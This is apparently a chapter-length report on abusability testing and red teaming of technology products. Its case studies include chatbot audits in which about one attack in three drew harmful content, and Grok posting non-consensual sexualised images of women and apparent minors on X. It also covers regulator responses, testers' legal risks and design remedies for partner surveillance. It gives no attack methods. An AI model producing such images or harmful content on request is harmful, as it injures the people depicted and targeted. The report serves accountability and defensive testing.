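Tests about elections have a clearer standard because testers can check answers against the official rules. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) assessed how accurately and completely six leading AI models explained voting procedures and access to voting in the United States. It also examined the models' sources and gaps between languages. A voter who gets the wrong deadline may lose her vote even if nobody meant to deceive her.

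A Canadian audit covered a wider range of harms. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in long conversations and found that roughly one attack in three ended with harmful content. The technical brief (Media Ecosystem Observatory, *Online Harms AI Audit*, 2026) covers 420 attacks in English and French, on the consumer apps and, where possible, on the versions sold to developers. The most resistant developer version failed less than 2% of the time, while the most permissive consumer app failed about two thirds of the time.

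### Grok and the photographs on X

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. At the end of 2025, a user could reply to a photograph that a woman had posted, mention @Grok, and ask it to put her in a bikini. Grok would then post the altered picture publicly, where she and her followers could see it. This abuse required no skill, and millions of people could see the results.

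AI Forensics, a European non-profit, studied what Grok was posting by collecting public posts instead of sending Grok requests. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) analysed 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January, along with 50,000 posts that mentioned it. In 53% of the images, people wore minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed somebody who looked 18 or younger, including some children who looked younger than five. Bouchaud checked these images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing.

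A Google AI model did most of the labelling, and Bouchaud confirmed the proportions on 100 images. The sample was incomplete, and the label "minimal attire" doesn't prove that the person shown objected. But 97.5% of the replies that mentioned Grok were to somebody else's post.

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in total, or 41% of its posts, and reported CCDH's estimate of just over three million sexualised images of men, women or children, or 65%. Both estimates imply about 4.5 million posts, so they seem to differ mainly in what they counted as sexualised and whom they included. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, adds that about 23,000 images probably showed minors. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands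 of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a researcher's count of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on a single day in early January.

X began by limiting the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. AI Forensics objected that X was making money from the restriction instead of removing the feature. On 15 January X announced further measures. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X blocked users everywhere from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, and blocked newly generated images of this kind where they were illegal.

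By 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%. X could evidently prevent most of this abuse within a couple of weeks once it decided to. However, Grok's separate website and app could still produce far more explicit material. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images of people who might be minors, according to its summary of the update. Later in the year, researchers told WIRED that the filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, but WIRED still found explicit videos, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

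Authorities in several countries reacted. The table draws on AI Forensics' timeline, an update from the British regulator Ofcom (2026), and Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | France | Opened an investigation into the deepfakes |
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of the year |
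| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened an investigation into X |
| 12 January | Malaysia and Indonesia | Blocked Grok |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation into xAI |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation |
| 3 February | UK Information Commissioner's Office | Opened an investigation into X and xAI over personal data |
| November | Virginia and Oregon | Sued over sexualised images of children |

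In February Ofcom was still gathering evidence on X and warned that such investigations typically take months. It also said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because British online safety law doesn't cover every chatbot. Outside tests have another use in American lawsuits. CCDH said that Virginia was using its research in a suit against Musk's companies, and that its earlier work on ChatGPT was helping Oregon in a separate suit against OpenAI.

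Little is public about what xAI or X tested before launch. In its risk reports for European regulators, X named generative AI as an important source of risk but didn't mention Grok, according to AI Forensics. xAI had signed the safety chapter of a voluntary European code, which commits companies to identifying risks including child abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Neither fact shows whether anyone at the companies tried the feature on a photograph of a consenting colleague. That test would have taken a few minutes, since users needed no tricks. If someone did run it, the failure was in deciding to launch anyway.

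### Paying for reports of abuse

Some companies have extended bug bounties from security flaws to abuse and bias. Facebook started a bounty for data abuse in April 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It offered rewards for evidence that an app was selling or passing on people's data, even if the app hadn't broken into any system.

In 2021 Twitter held a competition for reports of bias in the algorithm that chose which part of a picture to show in a preview. It published the code and offered a first prize of $3,500. The winner, graduate student Bogdan Kulynych, generated slightly different versions of the same artificial faces and found that the algorithm tended to favour those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants examined different groups of people and different writing systems, which a single team might not have thought of. Twitter had already begun to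 phase out automatic cropping, so it had little to lose by admitting the fault.

Bounties cover only the problems that a company agrees to pay for, which may well exclude those with a feature like Drop In. Like the DEF CON contest, they also favour problems that a tester can prove quickly. But a bounty gives the tester permission, which the groups that tested ChatGPT and Grok generally lacked.

### Contracts and computer-misuse law

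Outside testers may break a company's terms of service. For example, a tester might enter a false birth date to pose as a 13-year-old, or try to get around an AI product's safeguards, which AI companies' terms commonly forbid. The company can respond by closing the tester's account. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, saying that their method of collecting data threatened users' privacy.

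Companies can also sue. In 2023 X sued CCDH over its research on hate speech, arguing among other things that the group had broken X's terms by collecting posts automatically. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024 and found that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. A small organisation might not be able to afford to defend even a case it would win. Measurements like Bouchaud's also depend on collecting many posts from X.

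Computer-misuse law is in principle a more serious threat, because breaking it can lead to prison. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation. In 2021 the Supreme Court interpreted part of the law narrowly, so someone who sends unpleasant messages to a chatbot from their own account is probably at little risk. A tester who logs in to another person's account to imitate an abusive husband needs that person's consent, and may need the company's too.

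Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which its policy defines as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw or vulnerability. Dangerous diet advice from a chatbot isn't obviously a security flaw, so it's unclear whether the policy would protect a tester who finds it. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing. The UK Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990 without a defence for good-faith research.

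### Material that is illegal even in a test

Good intentions don't protect testers from laws against child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* says that US law forbids anyone to create or possess it, so companies can't use even simulated material in red teaming. The Canadian audit excluded this category for legal reasons, although it was one of the seven harms in the proposed law that the audit was examining. AI Forensics could study the Grok images because users had already made them. It passed the suspected abuse material it found in January to French authorities and an approved reporting organisation.

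Ofcom notes that since 6 February 2026 it has been illegal in the UK to create an intimate image of a person without their consent, or to ask for one. A tester could avoid some of the legal risk by using a photograph of an adult colleague who had freely agreed, but no such arrangement is possible with a child.

In November 2025, the UK government proposed a legal defence for technology testing as an amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model can produce child abuse images. The tests could also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government promised a group of experts to help keep the material secure and protect testers' wellbeing.

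The defence is much narrower than a general right to test. A campaign group or journalist would have no protection without authorisation, and the defence protects nobody until ministers have put the arrangements in place. It isn't clear that ministers have authorised anyone yet.

A separate part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a program or service designed or adapted to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The Act provides defences for people who act to prevent or investigate crime, for the security services, and for Ofcom and those who assist it. An outside tester might rely on the crime prevention defence but would have to prove it in court. These provisions weren't in force when the Act became law.

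The children's charity NSPCC objected that the testing defence lets developers test without obliging them to. Testing is also limited because abusers can remove the safeguards from some image models and run them on their own computers. An authorised body that tests the original version learns little about what someone has since adapted it to do.

### A safe harbour for testers

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith testers from legal action or account bans. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies offer both a legal and a technical safe harbour. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws and take care not to harm anyone (the legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for the same work (the technical one). An independent body, such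 as a university, could approve researchers in advance, and those who lost their accounts could appeal.

An obvious objection is that a stalker can claim to be a researcher. A company that sees someone repeatedly asking for a woman's address has good reason to close the account before investigating. Approving testers in advance helps, but a company that does the approving could turn away its harshest critics, which is why Longpre and colleagues wanted an independent body to do it. Judging testers partly by what they do afterwards, such as whether they report the flaw and keep private data confidential, would allow people without university backing to qualify.

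Companies may also worry that a safe harbour would require them to tolerate large amounts of harmful material on their systems. They can set limits in advance, such as asking testers to use invented people or consenting volunteers and to stop once they have shown that the system produces the harmful material. Testing whether Grok will undress someone in a picture, for instance, doesn't require a large number of images.

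A company's promise covers only the company's own actions. The company can't authorise a tester to create child abuse images, stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, or consent on behalf of a woman whose photograph a tester copied from her profile.

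## From a finding to a change in the product

Suppose testers of a family location app report that a husband can follow his wife's movements all day from his own phone. The engineers confirm the finding, then notice that a mother uses the same function to check that her ten-year-old has reached school. In both cases, one phone sends its location to another account in the family group. Hutchings argues that because the product has no way to distinguish care from control, developers "cannot patch the vulnerability without breaking the feature".

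She is right about any single request for a location. But the two uses often differ in ways a designer can work with. The mother probably doesn't mind if her son knows she can see him, while the husband may depend on secrecy. The mother also has little use for a record of where her son went every day last winter. The company can therefore change the conditions for tracking without identifying abusers, although each change also has a downside for honest users.

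### Five partial remedies

Hutchings thinks the industry should sometimes be more willing to add friction, which is extra effort that a designer creates on purpose. The app could ask each person once a month, on their own phone, whether they still want to share their location. That would stop a husband who switched on sharing while his wife was asleep and rarely has her phone, but not one who knows her PIN and sees the phone every night. It would also mean that if the son ignored the question and then got off at the wrong bus stop, the mother couldn't see where he was.

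The app could instead notify the wife whenever someone looks at her location. This makes secret tracking harder, but Hutchings warns that notifications and permission requests mean almost nothing when the abuser controls the device. The abuser can dismiss the message before she sees it. Many families would also switch off a notice that appeared ten times a day.

With symmetrical permissions, anyone who can see another person's location has to share their own. A couple might find this fair, but a husband can hide where he is by leaving his phone at the office. A woman who wants to know whether her violent former partner is nearby would have to show him where she is.

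Defaults protect people who never open the settings. The app could start with sharing switched off, delete each day's locations at midnight, and end a person's access when they move out. Hutchings points out that the person who leaves now has to work through several confusing systems to cut off the administrator. If access expired automatically, that work would fall to whoever wanted it to continue. These defaults wouldn't stop a determined administrator from changing the settings, but they might stop a man who would check the history only because he saw it there.

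The company could also remove the feature. This makes most sense when honest users can do without the part that an abuser needs, such as the recent locations that Freed and colleagues wanted to remove from a welcome screen. It makes less sense for the live map, because removing it would stop the mother as well as the husband from using it.

All five remedies work best against secret tracking. A husband who openly demands his wife's location, and threatens her if she stops sharing it, can get past most of them. Even if the company removed the map, he could make her send photographs of where she is. Hutchings's argument is therefore stronger for open coercion than for secret tracking, where a company can often remove the secrecy and keep the feature.

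### What real changes cost

In March 2021 the workplace messaging service Slack began letting users send anyone an email invitation to chat, even someone at another company. The sender could add a message, so a stranger who had a person's email address could send them abuse. Wood (2021), in *How to imagine the worst possible use of your product*, reported that Slack removed custom messages from invitations the same week. This fix had an unusually small downside, because honest senders who can no longer explain who they are in the invitation can do so in a separate email. A tester trying to upset somebody who doesn't use Slack would probably have found the problem before the launch.

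In 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers spread through WhatsApp in India, and mobs killed people. The company can't read its users' encrypted messages, so it made every message harder to forward, including useful ones such as flood warnings. In July 2018 it limited users in India to forwarding a message to five chats at once, and in January 2019 it extended the limit to the rest of the world. From April 2020, users could forward a message to only one chat at a time if it had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards. WhatsApp said the number of such messages then fell by 70%.

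That figure comes from the company and measures forwarding, not harm. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, de Freitas Melo and colleagues (2019) simulated the earlier limits and found that these could delay false stories considerably but not stop very popular ones. Users can also get around the limits by copying and pasting a message. The limits slow useful warnings too, although a delay of a few hours matters much less for a family photograph than for a rumour that might start a riot.

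The drone maker DJI used to block take-off near airports and other sensitive places, which Soltani cited as a good example. The blocks also stopped people with a good reason to fly, such as firefighters, who had to ask DJI to unlock the area. Because DJI had adopted the blocks voluntarily, it could also withdraw them, and it replaced most of them with warnings in much of Europe in 2024 and in the United States in January 2025. It argued that pilots should be responsible for where they fly and that regulators now had their own ways to identify drones. Its American announcement came days after a drone had damaged a firefighting plane over Los Angeles.

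Turk and Hutchings concluded in *Spy-oT* that makers of smart home devices should redesign access control and logs. Logs are hard to redesign because the same record can expose both the abuser and the victim. If everyone in a house can read the front door's log, a woman can see that her husband unlocked the door from his office at three o'clock, but he can also see that she was out from two until five.

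A designer could log remote commands and changes to permissions but leave out ordinary comings and goings. The log would then show the husband's remote unlocking without showing when his wife went out, but parents could no longer use it to check when their daughter came home. Deleting entries after a week limits what an abuser can learn, but it destroys evidence that a victim may need in court six months later. She could save a copy if the product let her do so without notifying the administrator.

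Equal permissions cause a similar problem. If both adults are administrators, either can remove the other, and the abuser may do it first. The product could delay removal by 48 hours and notify both people, but then a woman who wants to revoke her husband's access tonight has to wait two days. Slupska and Tanczer had the same difficulty with their reset button for a smart lock. Designers can move the risk from one situation to another, so they need to ask people who support survivors which is more dangerous.

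### When a safeguard causes harm

In *Security and Privacy Software Creators' Perspectives on Unintended Consequences* (Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024), a researcher who worked on an app for detecting stalkerware described one such mistake. After the team released a feature that warned users about spyware, complaints rose, some users deleted the app, and some abusers may have received the warning themselves. The app lets users decide whether to delete any spyware it finds, because deleting it can be dangerous.

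Harm of this kind is common enough that *Identifying Unintended Harms of Cybersecurity Countermeasures* (Chua, Parkin, Hutchings and colleagues, 2019) lists seven ways it can happen. Most of the examples in the table come from that paper's case studies. The reset button example comes from Slupska and Tanczer.

| Kind of harm | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | The problem moves elsewhere | Banned users gather on a platform with fewer rules |
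| Insecure norms | People feel safer than they are | Readers become less sceptical because a filter is supposed to catch false stories |
| Additional costs | Someone has to spend time or money | A victim hires a lawyer to get abusive posts removed |
| Misuse | Someone uses the safeguard to do harm | An abuser presses a reset button to cut off the victim |
| Misclassification | The safeguard confuses innocent and harmful behaviour | A system for detecting bots closes a real person's account |
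| Amplification | The safeguard makes the problem worse | Removing a false story draws attention to it |
| Disruption | One safeguard interferes with another | A victim throws away a monitored phone that contained evidence |

Several of these can follow from one decision, as with advice to throw away a phone. In one case study, Charlie monitors his partner Bob through Bob's phone. Discarding the phone would end that monitoring, but Bob may need it to apply for housing or money before he can leave. It may also hold evidence against Charlie and be Bob's best way of knowing what Charlie is doing. If he is instead given written advice on securing the phone, he may have little time alone to read it.

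Chua and colleagues built the list from five such scenarios and earlier research. It can prompt a team to look for side effects but can't show how often they occur. A company could use it by treating each fix as a new feature and repeating the original test. The tester who plays the husband gets the updated app, and the team checks what he learns when his wife uses the new protection.

### Timing, authority and contact with users

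Even a good fix needs somebody with the time and power to introduce it. Two groups of researchers asked the people who do this work about their employers. Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China for *Organization Matters* (2025), all of whom tested generative AI or worked closely with testers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 14 people who made security and privacy software, such as encrypted messengers and private browsers. Most were in the United States or the European Union, ten had more than a decade's experience, and 12 worked in organisations of 100 people or fewer.

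Testing usually came late. Eleven of the people in China described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then a serious finding can mean rebuilding the product. One team testing a weather system found that the testers could get into the back end and pause the sensors. The defenders couldn't fix this because the fault was in the system's basic design. Managers had enjoyed the team's first attack, which made the system invent weather disasters, and thought they could use the results to promote the product on social media. Once they understood how serious the problem was, they ordered the testers to stop. In another project, the boss hinted on the fifth day that the testers should let the defenders win.

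Most makers of security software had no formal process for anticipating harm at any stage. They waited for complaints, reviews or reports on the programming site GitHub. Covert surveillance will rarely come to their attention this way. One person said a fix could take a year.

Testers also tended to have little authority. In one Chinese government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A privacy engineer at a browser company told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that staff lacked the organisation's support to stop a feature over an ethical risk, and that nobody's full-time job was to think about such risks. Others said that everybody on the team shared the responsibility, which can mean that nobody has to act. The head of a password manager company recognised that a planned feature, which would show managers the websites their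 employees logged in to, could be used for surveillance, but the company still intended to release it.

Few of the testers in China used research about users to decide which harms to look for. When Ren and colleagues asked whom they were protecting, the answers included teenagers, people who easily believe false information, and "only consumers" of one shopping platform. Some tests covered only a list of forbidden words supplied by managers or officials. One company did recruit unusually aggressive users to join its attacks, but they could tell it more about attackers than about victims.

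Contact with users led to better results in a few cases. The makers of an AI therapy product had consulted psychologists, but people still found the standard psychological questionnaires confusing or too long when a chatbot presented them. The team shortened the questionnaires and arranged for a human counsellor to step in when a test user showed serious distress. The browser company's engineer was consulting centres for victims of domestic abuse because a protective feature might do more harm than good.

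The interviews also suggested an easier improvement, which is to give teams a checklist of topics to discuss. The software makers mentioned only a narrow set of harms at first, but when Sri Ramulu and colleagues asked about topics from nine published toolkits, many of them thought of consequences they hadn't considered before. This is good evidence that a checklist broadens a discussion, but it doesn't show that anyone later changed a product.

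Both groups of researchers found some of their interviewees through personal contacts, and several of the interviewees in China worked at universities. The interviews can show how findings get lost, but not how often, and they provide little evidence about companies the size of Amazon or Google. Interviewees may also have made themselves look better than they were, in which case their employers' processes could be even weaker than they described.

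### Has Meta automated its reviews?

The best-known dispute about a large company's internal reviews concerns Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. For years its employees examined planned changes for risks to privacy, to minors and to the spread of false or harmful content. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported on internal documents about a new system. According to the story, which OPB carried as *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), Meta planned to automate up to 90% of all risk assessments, with AI approving most of the changes that employees had previously debated.

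Meta told Fortune (2025) that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still relied on people for "novel or complex issues". But WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported that the documents also showed Meta was considering automation for sensitive subjects such as AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. In an interview with IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, Rob Sherman, a senior privacy official at Meta, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations". Meta said the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews.

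The documents are good evidence of a plan, but they can't show how much of it Meta carried out. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automated controls had reduced the need for manual reviews. That makes a complete denial hard to accept, but it doesn't confirm the 90% figure or show that AI now decides the sensitive cases.

Automation might improve some reviews. A program can check every small update for a known mistake, such as collecting users' locations without asking. It is less likely to detect a new kind of abuse, and somebody first has to decide which changes are low-risk. Drop In, for example, might have looked like a minor addition to a speaker that could already make calls. According to heise online's *Internal documents*, Meta's plan exempted the European Union because of its stricter laws, so legal duties evidently affect how a company reviews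 its products.

### Which laws require a test

Companies often have a duty to assess harm, but only rarely a duty to have someone play the attacker.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires | Is adversarial testing compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers of AI for uses such as hiring and credit decisions | Assess risks, including foreseeable misuse, and test the system before sale | No, other tests may be enough |
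| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | Evaluate the model and reduce its risks | Yes |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess risks every year and before major new functions | No |
| UK Online Safety Act | Social platforms, search engines and some other services | Assess risks, and reassess them before significant changes | No |
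| US product liability | Makers and sellers | Pay for injuries from defective products | No |
| EU ban on nudification apps | Companies that offer or use such AI | Stop the banned practice | No |

The AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Makers of high-risk AI will have to consider the risks of such misuse as well as those of normal use. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, explains that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Most smart speakers and trackers will probably fall outside the high-risk group, so even after 2028 these duties won't require their manufacturers to look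 for abuse by a partner.

Since August 2025, developers have had to carry out and document adversarial testing of general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale. This duty covers the model but not every product that contains it, so a company that connects a tested model to a database of home addresses may have no duty to test whether the product could be used for stalking. It is also unclear whether developers must test for harms that affect victims one at a time.

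Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms must assess risks to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights, among others. They must also consider how people could deliberately manipulate the service, for example with fake accounts. These risks are close to Soltani's idea of harm to society. Outside auditors check each platform's compliance every year, but a company can meet the duty to assess risks using data and expert opinion, without testing whether someone could, for example, open a thousand fake accounts.

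### Ofcom and Instagram Instants

The clearest current test of a duty to assess a feature before launch is in Britain, where Ofcom opened an investigation on 6 October 2026 into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants. It is Ofcom's first investigation of Meta under the Online Safety Act (Fox, 2026, *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act*).

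Instants, which Meta launched in May, lets people send photographs that disappear after one viewing. The News International's *UK regulator probes Meta over child safety risks in Instagram's 'Instants' feature* (2026) reports that the app sends each photograph immediately, with an undo button, and that many users accidentally shared pictures they had taken only to try the feature. Ofcom, the UK regulator, wants to establish whether Meta made a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of illegal content and of risks to children, but hasn't found that Meta broke the law.

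Meta says it carried out the assessment and informed Ofcom before the launch (Loupia, 2026, *Instagram : le Royaume-Uni enquête sur les risques de la fonction Instants*). It also points to safeguards that block screenshots, resharing and forwarding (Free Press Journal, *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks*). Meta and Ofcom may therefore disagree more about the quality of the assessment than about whether it was done.

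An hour of abusability testing would show the limits of the safeguards. One tester could photograph the screen with a second phone, which no block on screenshots can prevent. Another could pick up the sender's unlocked phone and look in the private archive where Instagram keeps a copy of each picture. A third could hand the app to someone who had never used it and see whether they sent a photograph by mistake. The law doesn't require any of these tests, although product tests are one possible source of evidence under Ofcom's guidance.

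Ofcom already challenges risk assessments it finds weak. In January 2026 it reported that it had reviewed 104 assessments, totaling more than 10,000 pages, in the previous year. It told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns, and all of them sent revisions or more information. Ofcom thought Snapchat's first revision still understated the likelihood of illegal content. Snapchat reassessed every category of harm only after Ofcom threatened enforcement. Companies that break the law risk fines of up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

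Higher risk ratings matter because they oblige Snapchat to introduce more safety measures. But Ofcom's announcement described a change to the risk assessment, and Ofcom still had to check whether the measures protected anyone. Ofcom confirmed in reply to an information request that companies don't have to submit their assessments unless it formally requests them. In May 2026 Ofcom announced that five services had promised to tell it whenever they updated an assessment before a significant change. TikTok said it would do so only where the law required it, according to Ofcom's update on the companies' responses. Early notice gives Ofcom a chance to object while the company can still change the design.

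### Liability and the nudification ban

American product liability law works in the opposite order, because a court usually considers the product after someone has suffered harm. Under strict liability, a maker or seller can owe damages for a defective product even after taking every precaution. *If somebody can use it, somebody can misuse it*, a newsletter article by a former software tester with legal training, explains that this liability includes injuries from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The article recommends that software teams borrow the idea, but doesn't argue that courts should apply the law to software. Whether an app counts as a product is still disputed in American courts.

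A physical tracker is an easier case for liability. In March 2024 a federal judge in California let negligence and product liability claims against Apple proceed for three people who said that stalkers had tracked them with AirTags. The judge didn't decide that the AirTag was defective. But the case shows why liability could matter for abuse, because an injured person may be able to sue without having bought the product. That partly answers Soltani's worry about victims who aren't customers.

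Liability gives companies mixed incentives. Testing can help a company fix a danger before it injures anyone, but a cautious lawyer may advise against writing a report that a victim could later use in court. Duties like those in the Online Safety Act reduce the temptation to write nothing down, because they require companies to keep written records.

The EU has gone further and banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A ban is the legal form of removal, the fifth remedy. It suits a product that has hardly any legitimate use, because there is little need to distinguish care from control.

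The AI Act's ban is harder to apply to general image generators, because the same tool can undress a stranger and design a swimwear advertisement. The ban is only days old, and nobody knows yet how strictly regulators will apply it to general tools such as Grok. It doesn't require red teaming, but a company that has never tested its safeguards on a photograph of a consenting adult can't know whether they work. Breaches of the Act's bans can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

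### Testing for show

Some critics think companies assess their products mainly to protect their reputation. In September 2025 the Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a British charity that campaigns for children's safety online, asked Ofcom to investigate Meta. It described a company culture in which safety was "a largely reactive and tick-box undertaking". The charity argued that a proper risk assessment would have caught risks that Meta was by then rushing to address.

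The interviews in China support the charge more directly, though not against Meta. The managers of the weather project liked the red team's results when those were useful for publicity, and stopped the attacks when they became inconvenient. An engineer on an online shopping platform told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety. It wanted to avoid the regulator's attention but thought the safest company would give customers a worse experience.

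Several products changed, but mostly under outside pressure. Slack acted after the public saw the flaw, Snapchat after a threat from Ofcom, and X after an international scandal over Grok. After Common Sense Media's tests, OpenAI disclosed the delay in parental alerts on its help pages. This better informed parents but did not improve the alerts. The AI therapy team is the best example here of a company changing its product because of its own testing, and it learned more from users' reactions than from an attack.

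This record probably understates what internal testing achieves. Failures become news, but the public rarely hears about a dangerous feature that a red team persuaded a company to drop before launch. The known cases therefore can't prove that most internal testing is just for show. A company's announcement that it has a red team doesn't prove that its testing is serious, either.

Companies could provide better evidence without publishing instructions for abusers. For each major launch, they could report how many findings they received beforehand, how many led to a change, how many they rejected and who decided. They could also say whether the testers had the power to delay the launch. If every finding led only to a new warning or help page, readers would have good reason to suspect that the company never seriously considered changing the product.
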